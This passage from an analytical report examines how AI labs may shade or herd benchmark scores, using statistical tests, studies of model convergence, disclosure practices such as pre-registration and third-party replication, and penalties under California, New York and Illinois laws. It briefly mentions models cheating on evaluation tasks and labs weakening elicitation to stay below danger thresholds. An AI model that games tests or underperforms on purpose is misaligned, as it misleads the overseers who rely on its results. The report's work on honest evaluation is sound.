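We can apply the same test to AI scores. Suppose five labs each report about 75% on a benchmark with 500 tasks, and their scores have a standard deviation of only 0.3 points, or one and a half tasks. The standard error of each score is 1.94 points. If *k* is the number of labs and *s* the observed standard deviation, the test compares the two with

$$X = \frac{(k-1)s^2}{SE^2} = \frac{4 \times 0.3^2}{1.94^2} \approx 0.096$$

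If the models are equally good and their errors are independent, *X* follows a chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom. A value this low would occur about one time in a thousand, so somebody seems to have adjusted a score.

But the standard error of 1.94 points assumes that each lab draws its own 500 tasks at random. All five labs run the same 500 tasks, so we should expect their results to agree, just as we would if five pollsters questioned the same 500 people.

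Suppose each model always solves 350 of the tasks, always fails 100, and has a 50% chance on each of the other 50. The average score is still 75%, but only those 50 tasks can make the labs' scores differ. The result of the test depends heavily on how many such tasks there are:

| Assumption | Standard deviation due to chance | How often the spread would be 0.3 points or less |
|---|---|---|
| Each lab draws its own tasks | 1.9 points | 1 in 900 |
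| Same tasks, 200 of them uncertain | 1.4 points | 1 in 260 |
| Same tasks, 50 uncertain | 0.7 points | 1 in 20 |
| Same tasks, 20 uncertain | 0.4 points | 1 in 4 |

Running each model many times on the same tasks would show which row is closest to the truth, because the variation between runs shows how much the labs' scores should differ by chance. The researcher would also need to know how many runs each lab averaged. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, the science test. With 50 uncertain tasks, averaging 16 runs would cut the standard deviation from 0.7 points to less than 0.2, and a spread of 0.3 would no longer look narrow.

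Labs also complicate the test when they report their best run. The best score from ten runs varies about 40% less than the score from a single run. If all five labs published their best of ten, their scores would be too high but also closer together, even if none of them knew the others' scores. A narrow spread can therefore result from shading without herding.

The test can also miss herding. If five models would honestly score between 65% and 85%, and the labs shade their scores into a range of 70% to 80%, the published spread is still much wider than chance would produce. A single outsider could test for herding better by rerunning all five models, ideally with each lab's own harness, and checking whether the new scores are further apart than the published ones.

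### What the existing data show

In Epoch AI's comparison of GPQA Diamond scores, the seven self-reported scores have a standard deviation of 8.0 points, compared with 8.2 for Epoch's own scores for the same models. If weaker labs had raised their claims a long way toward the leaders', the self-reported scores would be noticeably closer together than Epoch's.

The weaker models' scores also fell about as much as the stronger models' when Epoch reran the test. The published figures were on average 1.1 points higher than Epoch's for the three models that scored above 80%, and 1.2 points higher for the other four. But this comparison covers only seven models, released at different times, on one benchmark, and Epoch's standard errors are large enough that a good deal of mild herding could go undetected.

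The closest thing to a broader test comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which uses models' scores on many benchmarks to place them on a common capability scale. It compares two groups of benchmarks created in 2024 or later: nine on which at least one of eight large labs had published a score, and ten on which none had. If labs tune their models for the benchmarks they report, or report scores selectively, the models should look more capable on the first group.

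They did, but only by 0.12 units, or two to three months of progress. Random splits of the benchmarks produced differences this large about a fifth of the time, so the result isn't statistically significant. The result is some evidence against large distortions, although a test with 19 benchmarks could easily miss a small one. The test also can't detect herding itself, because if a weak lab raised its claim and a strong lab lowered its own by the same amount, the average would stay the same.

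### Tests based on rivals' announcements

A more direct test would be to check whether scores bunch just above a rival's latest figure. Without shading or selection, a new model should be about as likely to score one point below the previous leader as one point above. If 13 of 16 close results were above, chance would be an unlikely explanation, since it produces a split at least that lopsided only about 2% of the time.

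Labs can see the figure they need to beat. *The novelty exposed* (2026), a review of 40 technical reports on open-weight models, finds that 22 copied some or all of their comparison scores from other reports. But honest labs' scores would cluster too, because a lab may keep improving its model until it beats the leader and only then release it, or leave out benchmarks on which it narrowly loses. Academic researchers have a similar habit. *Position* (2026) finds that often more than 30% of the papers at major AI conferences claim state-of-the-art performance in their abstracts. People who publish mainly when they are ahead will report many narrow wins even if they never alter a score.

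GPT-5's 0.4-point lead over Claude Opus 4.1 on SWE-bench Verified would look suspicious under this test, even though OpenAI had chosen its subset of tasks months before. A researcher would need to compare many launches to keep such individual explanations from deciding the result, and would still struggle to distinguish shading from good timing.

Another test is whether the gap between first-party and third-party results grows just after a rival publishes. This would remove some of the ambiguity, because a real improvement in the model should raise both results. The largest collection of such gaps appears to be in SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026), a fellowship project by Sam Donahue. It has 194 pairs of scores, each a first-party and a third-party result for the same model and benchmark. The first-party results were 5.0 points higher on average (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 6.6), and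 the gap didn't differ significantly between American and Chinese labs.

That average is much larger than the 1.1 points in Epoch AI's comparison, but it may not mean much. SPAR's *How We Built This* describes a gap of 0.2 points as typical of the overall average. A few very large gaps could explain the difference between the two figures, and those gaps could come from pairs that don't match. The project used language models to match names and test conditions, and its own audit found 27 problems with the method, including a bias in which variants it compared.

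Large gaps can also have ordinary causes. Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA Diamond for its October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured 55%, plus or minus three points. Epoch attributed the difference to test settings. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) found a smaller bias of this kind among embedding models, which turn text into numbers so software can search it. Most of their published scores were higher than the median across other reasonable prompts. The paper notes that a developer may report the prompt that worked best during development without meaning to mislead anyone.

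Donahue didn't test whether the gaps depend on when rivals publish, and 194 pairs might be too few to tell. His confidence interval implies that individual gaps have a standard deviation of about 11 points. If half the pairs came from launches soon after a rival's, the average gap in that half would have to be about three points larger for the difference to be statistically significant. It would probably have to be larger still, because several pairs can come from the same model. There may also be few quiet periods to compare with, since first place on Epoch's index has changed hands about every seven weeks. A rival's launch can also make a lab hurry, which leads to more careless errors, and these can favour the lab.

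Researchers could also check archived web pages for scores that labs revised after a rival's launch. Fortune used such pages to trace OpenAI's edits to its Astra announcement. But those edits began within hours of OpenAI's own launch, so they don't show that OpenAI was responding to a competitor's new claim.

Revisions are hard to interpret because a rival's launch can prompt an honest recheck. For example, a lab that adopts a better harness published by a competitor may find that its old score was too low. Labs also rarely need to revise an old score when they can release a new model a few weeks later. A quick response to a rival, such as Sam Altman's promise to match Anthropic on outside evaluators, isn't necessarily misleading.

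These tests would be more convincing in combination. Suppose first-party scores bunched just above rivals' figures, but third-party scores for the same models and benchmarks didn't. A lab's choice of harness or its decision to report only its best run could explain the difference, and either would be shading if readers took the result as typical. Good timing couldn't explain it, because a model that was really one point ahead should usually stay ahead when somebody else tests it.

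### Models that really do converge

The main alternative explanation to herding is that labs publish similar scores because their models have become similar. Raman and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect this and evidence that it is happening.

In their model, each developer divides its spending among several abilities, such as mathematics and coding. It earns more when its model is more likely to beat the others:

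$$u_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\sum_k w_k\,\sigma(\theta_{i,k}-\theta_{j,k}) - c(x_i)$$

Here *N* is the number of developers, θᵢₖ is developer *i*'s capability in category *k*, and *w*ₖ is the weight of that category. The function σ turns a difference in capability into a chance of winning, and *c* is the cost of the total investment *x*ᵢ. Developers in this model can improve their capabilities, whereas in the leaderboard game of Chen and colleagues capability was fixed and developers could only tune for the test.

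In a theoretical model where no developer misreports anything, developers that turn money into capability in similar ways can still end up with similar strengths. A developer that finds coding unusually cheap to improve has a reason to stay better at coding. Improvement also tends to get harder as an AI system gets better, so developers that are behind can catch up with the leader under some conditions.

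Raman and colleagues then looked at Arena's ratings for 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026. They studied 106 occasions when one of 12 developers replaced its top-rated model. The new model gained an extra 4.8 points in a category for every ten points by which the old one had trailed its best rival there.

Luck could produce part of this pattern, because a model whose rating is low by chance will seem behind, and its successor will then seem to have improved. To estimate the effect, Raman and colleagues randomly split a sample of votes in half and compared the ratings from each half. Luck alone produced about one point of apparent catch-up for every ten points of gap, much less than 4.8.

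A further test in the paper doesn't support the idea that developers work hardest where a rival has beaten them. When Raman and colleagues separated a developer's own weakness from its rivals' strength, a stronger rival didn't predict a stronger new model. From their standard error, we estimate that a rival ten points stronger predicts at most about 1.5 points of extra capability, at 95% confidence. Developers improved where they were weak, whether or not the competition there was unusually good. This looks more like easy progress in neglected areas than an effort to match a particular rival.

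The top of the leaderboard has also become more crowded. The number of developers with a model within 100 points of the leader rose by a factor of 2.4 between July 2024 and September 2026, so the crowding doesn't come only from a few companies releasing more models. Usage on OpenRouter has spread out too. The effective number of developers there, which gives more weight to those with more traffic, rose by a factor of 2.7 between January 2025 and August 2026. Prices and automatic routing affect that traffic, but the spread is what we would expect if customers had more good alternatives.

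Arena ratings are better evidence of real convergence than launch tables, because visitors decide the ratings and a lab can't raise its own by reporting a different number. The evidence is imperfect, since labs can tune a model for Arena or pick the luckiest of many private variants. But the ratings have moved much closer together, so I would expect published scores to have done the same even if every lab had reported its best estimate.

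The models still have different strengths, though. Raman and colleagues compared each developer's performance across eight categories, adjusting for its overall level. In 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, the developer was either relatively strong in every quarter or relatively weak in every quarter. For instance, Cohere did better than expected in creative writing, and Anthropic did worse than expected in the English category.

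Lasting differences between labs' models could help a researcher look for herding. If independent tests show that one lab's models are better at coding and another's at mathematics, the labs' launch tables should show the same differences. Nearly equal scores in both subjects would be suspicious, provided the benchmarks measured the same skills as the independent tests.

### Equal scores at the mathematical olympiad

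In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that its AI model had scored 35 out of 42 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. That score was the minimum for a gold medal. OpenAI announced its result first, after three former medallists had graded its model's proofs. Google DeepMind followed two days later, after the olympiad's own graders had marked its model's proofs by the same rules they used for students.

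Both models scored 35 points, exactly the threshold for gold. Each solved five of the olympiad's six problems, which are worth seven points apiece, and failed the hardest one. The marking system makes identical scores like these likely, although they would look suspicious in a bunching test.

Herding is also an unlikely explanation because of the order of the announcements. Google DeepMind made the second claim, but it couldn't adjust a score that the official graders had set. OpenAI's graders could have been too generous, but OpenAI had no published Google score to match. It also released the proofs, so any mathematician could check them. OpenAI's choice of graders leaves slightly more doubt about its exact score, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI shaded it. (The same questions about who chose the graders, and whether outsiders can read the proofs, apply to the olympiad claims that Huawei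 and Xiaohongshu made in 2026.)

Even the official grading covered only the proofs. The olympiad's organisers said they couldn't verify how much computing power the models had used or whether people had helped them. A company could therefore report a correct, independently graded score and still lead readers to overestimate what its model can do alone.

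## Which disclosure practices reduce distortion, and how well do they work?

Committing to tests in advance and letting outsiders repeat them probably reduce distortion the most, because both limit what a lab can choose after seeing its results. Reporting runs, settings and error bars mostly helps careful readers correct for distortion. No published study seems to have measured how much any of these practices changes what AI labs claim, so the case for them rests on theory, surveys of current reporting and experience in medicine.

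### Why silence should be bad news

According to one economic argument, labs should disclose their results without any pressure. In separate 1981 papers, Grossman (*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*) and Paul Milgrom reasoned that buyers should treat a seller's silence as bad news.

Suppose five labs' models score 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 on a test, and readers know these scores but not which model got which. If every lab stays silent, readers will guess 70 for each model, so the labs at 80 and 90 do better by publishing. The other three average 60, so the lab at 70 publishes too. The remaining two average 55, so the lab at 60 publishes, and readers can work out that the last model scored 50. Economists call this process unravelling.

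*What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) gives the example of a salesman whose chart shows that one furnace has a lower lifetime cost. The 1981 argument implies that the buyer should ask what the salesman left off the chart.

Unravelling requires conditions that AI labs only partly meet. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* points out that antifraud laws must be strong enough to keep sellers truthful and that disclosure must cost nothing. The economists Hotz and Xiao similarly say that sellers must be able to disclose quality cheaply and in a way buyers can verify.

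Readers also need to know that a silent lab has a result to hide, and they often don't know which tests an AI lab ran. A silent lab may have nothing to report, so readers can't assume the worst. Suppose a model's score is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and readers think there is a 50% chance that the lab ran the test. In equilibrium, readers assume a score of about 41 for any silent lab, and every lab that scored below 41 stays silent. Even if readers are 90% sure that the lab ran the test, a lab benefits from hiding any score below about 24.

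Checking a result also takes a lot of work. The theory assumes that a lab either tells the truth or says nothing, but a lab can also publish a true figure that readers will misread, such as the best result from ten runs. An outsider may need weeks to find this out.

Labs sometimes have a good reason to withhold test details, such as keeping dangerous information about biological weapons from criminals. Readers who can't tell whether a lab is doing this or hiding an embarrassing result will give it some benefit of the doubt, and a lab with something to hide can take advantage of that.

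Finally, the theory assumes that readers know what a seller would want to hide. A lab that says nothing about its model's programming ability probably got a low score. But if it says nothing about hacking ability, the score could be low enough to disappoint customers or high enough to cross a safety threshold.

### What each practice can prevent

Since silence doesn't reliably count against a lab, readers need more specific disclosures. Each of the main proposals deals with some forms of shading and leaves others open:

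| Practice | Shading it blocks | Shading it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| List every variant and run | Presenting the best of many as typical | Benchmark-specific tuning, runs missing from the list |
| Fix tests and thresholds in advance | Dropping bad results, reinterpreting a threshold | Weak elicitation, choosing easy tests at the start |
| Publish the harness, computing budget and excluded tasks | Hidden advantages in the setup | Disclosed advantages that readers overlook |
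| Give error bars | Presenting noise as a lead | Any bias that affects every run |
| Rerun rivals under the same settings | Comparing a tailored setup with a standard one | A shared setup that suits the lab's own model |
| Release transcripts | Counting cheating as success | Choosing which transcripts to release |
| Have a third party repeat the result | Lucky runs, results that depend on undisclosed settings | Benchmark-specific tuning, which also raises the third party's score |
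| Declare redactions | Presenting partial evidence as complete | Removing the evidence that matters most |

A list of runs lets readers correct for selective reporting. If a lab says that 80% was the best of ten runs on 500 tasks, a reader can subtract up to about three points. But usually only the lab knows whether the list is complete. A leaderboard such as Arena is better placed to publish a complete list because it runs the private tests itself.

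Error bars can give false confidence. A lab that tunes a model heavily for a benchmark and tests it 100 times will get a very precise score, but the score may still exaggerate the model's general ability.

Equal settings don't remove the effects of tuning, so tune-before-test gives every model the same extra training before testing. Outsiders also can't run competing models on a benchmark that a lab keeps private. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, notes that OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 with a score of 73.1% on an internal coding benchmark. OpenAI compared this with 68.5% for its own previous model and gave no scores for other companies' models.

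A disclosure reduces shading only if it changes what an ordinary reader concludes. OpenAI put an asterisk on the SWE-bench Pro score in its GPT-5.5 announcement and noted that labs had seen evidence of memorisation. Anthropic put a similar warning in a footnote for Claude Opus 4.7. Ganhotra complains that both labs kept reporting the scores. The footnotes help a careful reader, but OpenAI's later footnote about Astra's harness didn't stop journalists from comparing 99.9% with 7.8%.

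### Registering a test before the results

The most relevant evidence on choosing tests in advance comes from medicine. When researchers register a clinical trial, they record in a public database which outcome will decide whether the treatment worked. They can still measure other outcomes, but they can't quietly make the most flattering one the main result. A 1997 American law created one such database, ClinicalTrials.gov.

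Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by one American government institute:

| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered before publication | None | All |
| Significant benefit on the main outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |

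Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related outcome other than their main one. If researchers had been free to call that the main result, 12 to 14 of the 25 trials (48% to 56%) could have claimed success, depending on whether the 12 include the two that succeeded on their main outcome. That would be close to the earlier rate.

Kaplan and Irvin also checked whether the later trials were less likely to show a benefit because they compared new drugs with effective old ones. That doesn't explain the difference, since about the same share of trials used a placebo in both periods. Company support is also an unlikely explanation, because companies supplied money or drugs for 23 of the 25 later trials, which would more likely make the results look better than worse.

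But registration may not have caused the fall. Every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, so the comparison can't separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes around 2000. Ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which left less benefit for a new treatment to add. The government institute had also become directly involved in nearly 80% of the trials. Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge that their study doesn't allow causal conclusions.

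Another problem is that funding for 12 of the later trials began before the 1997 law, so their researchers can't have registered them on ClinicalTrials.gov at the start. They may still have registered before seeing any results, but the study shows only that they did so before publication.

Registration would be easier to evade in AI than in medicine. A heart trial takes years, while a lab can run many benchmarks in hours and then register only those with scores it likes. To prevent this, a lab would have to register its tests before it finished training the model, or let somebody else keep the questions until the official run.

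A lab that doesn't want competitors to see its plans that early could instead publish a hash of each one, a short code calculated from a file. Editing the file changes the code, so when the lab later released a plan, anyone could check that it matched the published hash. The lab would also have to account for every hash it published. Otherwise, it could register ten plans and reveal only the one that made it look best.

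Setting thresholds in advance helps in a similar way. In one example from a proposed reporting standard, a lab registers beforehand that a score below 60% on a laboratory troubleshooting test would be strong evidence that its model lacks expert skill. The lab couldn't then raise the threshold to 65% after its model scored 63%. Anthropic's threshold of a "sustained" doubling in research speed would have been less open to dispute if Anthropic had specified the period, baseline and calculation beforehand.

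However, a firm threshold also gives a lab more reason to aim for a result just below it. Auditors in Gujarat reported many readings just under the pollution limit, and a lab could get a similar result by trying less hard to elicit a dangerous ability. Thresholds set in advance therefore work best when the lab also commits to how much effort it will put into eliciting the ability.

### What developers and evaluators report now

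*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) is the largest survey of AI reporting. It combines public records of about 102,000 results, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks as of June 2026. Of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs, 98.2% had results from only one party.

That party is often a leaderboard or independent evaluator. For example, third parties produced 186 of the 213 results for GPT-5. Only the developer had reported a result for about 15% of combinations involving benchmarks that test AI agents, and for less than 1% of those involving safety benchmarks. The 98.2% figure therefore mainly reflects how rarely anyone has repeated a measurement, and is weak evidence that most scores come only from developers.

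Few results come with enough detail to repeat them. Reuel and colleagues looked for two basic settings, the temperature (how random the model's answers are) and the maximum length of an answer, and for agents, also the plan and limits of the test. They found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one of these, and that every agent result lacked the plan and limits.

For 180 combinations that both developers and third parties had measured, developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while third parties' records contained 16.6% of them on average. Both figures may be too low, because the database is incomplete and may omit settings that a lab published in a footnote or separate technical report. Even so, a reader who has to search for the settings faces much the same problem as one who can't find them.

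When nearly every result lacks its settings, a reader has no reason to think worse of any particular lab for leaving them out, so unravelling can hardly begin.

Organisations that measured the same thing often disagreed. Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases with comparable scores from different organisations, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold. GPT-5's scores on MATH-500, a mathematics test, ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%.

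These disagreements aren't good evidence of shading. The threshold doesn't account for chance, and the organisations may have used different settings or even tested different models. One entry gives Llama 3.2 scores of 20.9% and 61.8% on the same benchmark, but Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes. This is an argument for disclosure, because the records don't show whether such a gap comes from shading, a different setting or a mislabelled model.

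In the survey, the median benchmark had only 10.7% of the recommended documentation, but the project had generated documentation cards for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Among the benchmarks used to test GPT-5, those with a card scored 93% and the rest 11%. The median is therefore probably low largely because most benchmarks didn't have a card yet.

### A standard for dangerous-capability tests

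STREAM, the source of the 60% example, is a standard for reporting tests of whether AI models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developed it with advice from 23 experts in government, research, civil society and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

- what threat the test concerns, and which scores would show that a model has or lacks the ability
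- how many questions there are, and who or what grades them
- which model version the lab tested, with which safeguards, and how it tried to elicit the ability
- average or maximum scores, the number of runs and the uncertainty
- how human experts or another comparison group performed
- what the lab concluded, what evidence would have changed its mind, and whether anyone disagreed.

A report earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. The standard covers only reporting, so a lab could get full marks for accurately describing a poor test. Reuel and colleagues worry that a developer could similarly misuse their own cards by presenting a completed card as proof of a rigorous evaluation.

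Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared three reports from spring 2025 with the standard. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so at most 23 applied to one test:

| Report | Best-documented test: criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 11 of 20 |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
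| Google DeepMind Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by one or more reports, so each lab could improve by copying what its competitors already did. No report met any of the other seven, which included fully describing how the lab had tried to elicit the ability and specifying what evidence would have reversed its conclusions.

Missing details could easily change a reader's view of a model. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models, which showed progress but not how capable the model was. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other sources. Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The comparison is imperfect because the experts had answered a harder version of one test.

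OpenAI's o3 report compared o3 with an earlier model, o1, on a virology test in which they had to pick one correct answer. Both scored 59%, so o3 appeared no better than o1. SecureBio, which created the test, later gave both models a harder version in which they had to identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

This case shows how an easy test format can hide progress in a dangerous ability. Disclosing the format would alert an expert to the problem, but only another test could show how much o3 had improved. The case isn't evidence of shading, because OpenAI had disclosed the format and SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommended version.

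The comparison covers only three reports, all published before STREAM, so it doesn't show whether the standard improves reporting. All three people who scored the reports had helped write the standard, though they let the companies comment before finalising the scores. Repeating the comparison with recent reports would show whether reporting has changed, but any improvement might have happened without STREAM.

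### Letting outsiders check the work

Ganhotra proposes a rule for coding benchmarks, "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Anyone who publishes a score would also have to report how they reviewed the tasks, what unstated requirements the tests check, what they did to limit leaks, and a second score on any cleaner subset.

SWE-bench Pro shows why this would be useful. OpenAI recommended the benchmark in February 2026 but withdrew the recommendation in July, after its audit found that about 30% of the public tasks were broken. It didn't publish a list of the broken tasks. By July, the highest score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

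If the leading model solved 80.3% of the 731 public tasks and 30% of those tasks are broken, its score on the sound tasks could be anywhere from about 72% to 100%, depending on how many broken ones it passed. Anyone could calculate the exact figure from a list of the broken tasks and the model's result on each task.

Transcripts allow a deeper check because outsiders can see how the model reached its answers. METR got three very different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on which attempts it counted as cheating. Outsiders could apply a different rule and regrade the attempts if a lab released every transcript, but not if it released only the final score.

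Having a third party repeat an evaluation catches problems that no list of settings would reveal, including honest mistakes by the developer. This works best when the evaluator gets the released version of the model, chooses its own runs and uses some questions that the lab hasn't seen. Rerunning the same public benchmark will reproduce any benefit from tuning or leaked answers. If the model is unreleased, the evaluator needs the lab's cooperation, for example through an embedded assessment.

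Evaluators need to disclose their methods too. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian government department ISED asks them to explain what an evaluation is meant to inform and to document their metrics, data and procedures. An international network of government institutes has also published advice for third parties (NAAIMES, 2026), which covers existing automated tests, mostly of capability. The advice should make the results of these tests easier to repeat, though they are already the kind that outsiders can check most easily.

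### One claim, fully disclosed

Consider a typical launch claim, "Model A scores 78%, ahead of Model B's 76%", for a benchmark with 500 tasks. With invented details, a full disclosure might read:

> Model A solved 390 of 500 tasks (78.0%) and Model B solved 380 (76.0%). The difference is 2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −3 to +7, so we can't tell from this test which model is better. We tested three variants of A, which scored 74.2%, 76.8% and 78.0%, and are releasing the third. We ran each variant and Model B once, in the same public harness, with one attempt per task and the same computing budget. B's developer reports 77.4% in its own harness. We chose this benchmark before we finished training A and excluded no tasks. An outside evaluator repeated our test of A and got 77.2%. We have published every transcript except 12 that contain working attacks on real software. The evaluator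 has read those and agrees with our grading.

If we treat the two scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.78 \times 0.22}{500} + \frac{0.76 \times 0.24}{500}} \approx 0.027$$

or about 2.7 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 5.2 points on each side of the two-point lead, so it easily includes zero. At these scores, the benchmark would need about 3,400 tasks for a two-point lead to be significant.

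A task-by-task comparison would be more sensitive. By the usual approximation, Model A's ten-task lead would be significant only if there were roughly 25 or fewer tasks on which one model succeeded and the other failed.

The list of variants weakens the claim further. If the three variants were equally good and their errors independent, the highest of their scores would be about 1.6 points too high on average, which is most of the lead. The true inflation is probably smaller because all three were tested on the same tasks, and the evaluator's 77.2% suggests that the third variant is about that good.

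### What disclosure costs

The full disclosure is about 15 times as long as the original claim and much less useful for selling Model A. If only one lab discloses this much, it may lose customers to a competitor that publishes only its best run.

Detailed disclosure also gives critics more material, as Anthropic found with its Risk Reports. A leaderboard can reduce this disadvantage by requiring the same information from everyone it ranks, and a legal duty could do the same for a whole industry.

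Publishing test questions or transcripts can spoil a benchmark, because developers may train later models on them, deliberately or by accident. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes PeerBench, a system that keeps questions secret until the test. Organisers would publish hashes of the questions and answers in advance, record each run in signed logs, and release old questions after replacing them. Outsiders could then check the test without helping anyone prepare for it.

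PeerBench is a prototype, so its design is plausible but unproven. Secret tests also require trust in whoever writes and grades them. Because the owner of a private benchmark otherwise controls access, updates and scoring, Wohnig and colleagues want a network of reviewers to share that control. For existing tests, a lab could at least publish one representative question, which Reed and colleagues argue is far less risky than releasing the whole benchmark.

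Some information could help people misuse a model, such as the exact prompts that got it to explain part of a weapon's production. STREAM lets a lab withhold such details without losing marks if an independent organisation has seen them and the report includes a statement from that organisation. This is much better than an unexplained gap, but readers must trust an organisation that may depend on the lab for access.

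Trade secrets are harder to deal with. A good method for eliciting a model's abilities may be commercially valuable, and Anthropic gave a similar reason for redacting parts of METR's work. An outside organisation could again confirm that the lab had followed good practice. But because a lab can describe almost any embarrassing detail as commercially sensitive, the organisation would also have to judge whether each secret was worth protecting.

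Requiring labs to publish every test result can also discourage testing. Suppose a model is equally likely to score 40 or 80 on a new test, so readers assume 60 if they know the lab hasn't run it. If the lab has to publish the result, readers' estimate will still be 60 on average, and the lab will have paid for the test. If the lab can publish an 80 but hide a 40, it has more reason to run the test. The requirement would therefore work better with a list of tests that every lab has to run.

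## What changes when a misleading claim can be punished?

A penalty deters a lab from shading its claims only if the expected penalty exceeds the expected gain. Three American states have passed laws against misleading statements about catastrophic AI risks, but the fines are fairly small. Ordinary benchmark scores still fall under older advertising and investment laws.

### The arithmetic of deterrence

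Suppose a lab gains *G* by shading a claim, and there is a probability *p* that somebody catches and punishes it. If the total sanction *S* includes fines, legal costs and lost business, shading pays when

$$G > pS$$

The chance of punishment usually rises with the amount of shading, because a small distortion looks like noise. Take an invented example in which a lab understates its model's score on a hacking test so that it can skip some safeguards. Each point saves the lab $1 million. The chance of punishment is 0.5% for one point and rises with the square of the understatement:

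| Understatement | Chance of punishment | Net gain if the sanction is $1 million | If it is $20 million | If it is $40 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 2% | $1.98 million | $1.6 million | $1.2 million |
| 5 points | 12.5% | $4.9 million | $2.5 million | $0 |
| 10 points | 50% | $9.5 million | $0 | −$10 million |

A $1 million sanction hardly matters here, because even if punishment were certain, the lab would lose only what it saves by understating the score by one point. The lab does best by understating the score by five points if the sanction is $20 million, and by 2.5 points if it is $40 million. Doubling the chance of punishment would have the same effect as doubling the sanction. Heavier penalties therefore reduce shading without eliminating it, and the shading that remains is the hardest kind for outsiders to detect.

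### False, misleading and vague claims

A rule against false statements would miss nearly all shading, because shading uses real measurements. Suppose a lab runs a test five times, averages 75%, and publishes only its best score, 80%. It hasn't said anything false. A rule against misleading statements can cover this claim, but the enforcer has to show what readers would infer from it and that the gap between 80% and 75% mattered to them.

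Vague claims are harder to punish than specific ones. American courts often treat a phrase like "our safest model yet" as puffery, meaning sales talk that no reasonable person relies on. If a lab can get into trouble only for specific claims, such as numbers, its lawyers will prefer vague wording.

Saying nothing is often safer still. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that a company doesn't break the main rule against misleading investors merely by staying silent, but can break it if leaving out a fact makes something it did say misleading. By the same reasoning, a lab would be safe if it published no hacking score, but might not be if it published only its lowest.

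### Three similar state laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 contain almost identical bans on misleading statements. Frontier developers, meaning those that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers, meaning those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks.

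These laws define catastrophic risk narrowly. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines it as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

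| Law | Ban in force from | Who receives reports or checks compliance | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | New office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027 | Emergency management agency and, from 2028, private auditors | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

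In each state, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. The penalties also apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that misleads the public about catastrophic risk breaks the law but can't be fined under it.

A lab could break the bans by hiding a dangerous ability or by falsely claiming one to look powerful. But the bans don't cover ordinary capability claims, such as OpenAI's comparison of 99.9% with 7.8% on a set of puzzle games, and they don't bind evaluators such as METR or Arena.

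All three laws exempt a statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. This exemption would probably protect Anthropic's public claim in August that AI had not yet doubled its research speed. An attorney general would first have to show that the claim concerned catastrophic risk or Anthropic's compliance with its framework. Anthropic could then point out that its private central estimate was also below two. The case against a lab would be much stronger if it had told the public "less than two" while privately estimating three.

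Legislators weakened the penalties before finalizing the laws. An analysis by the California Legislature lists amendments that cut SB 53's maximum from $10 million to $1 million and added the good-faith exemption. New York also cut its maximum penalties by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The original maximums were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one.

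From 2027, a large developer that repeats a misleading statement in all three states could face up to $7 million in penalties. In the invented example, a developer that understated the score by ten points would still gain $6.5 million after paying the maximum. The laws don't specify whether a sentence that appears on ten web pages counts as one violation or ten, which could matter more than the cap.

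### How the states could find out

The laws may do more to increase the chance of being caught than to increase the consequences. In California, large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of AI, normally every three months. A lab that gives the state a more worrying account than it gives the public creates evidence against itself, but only officials can compare the two, because the summaries are exempt from public-records requests.

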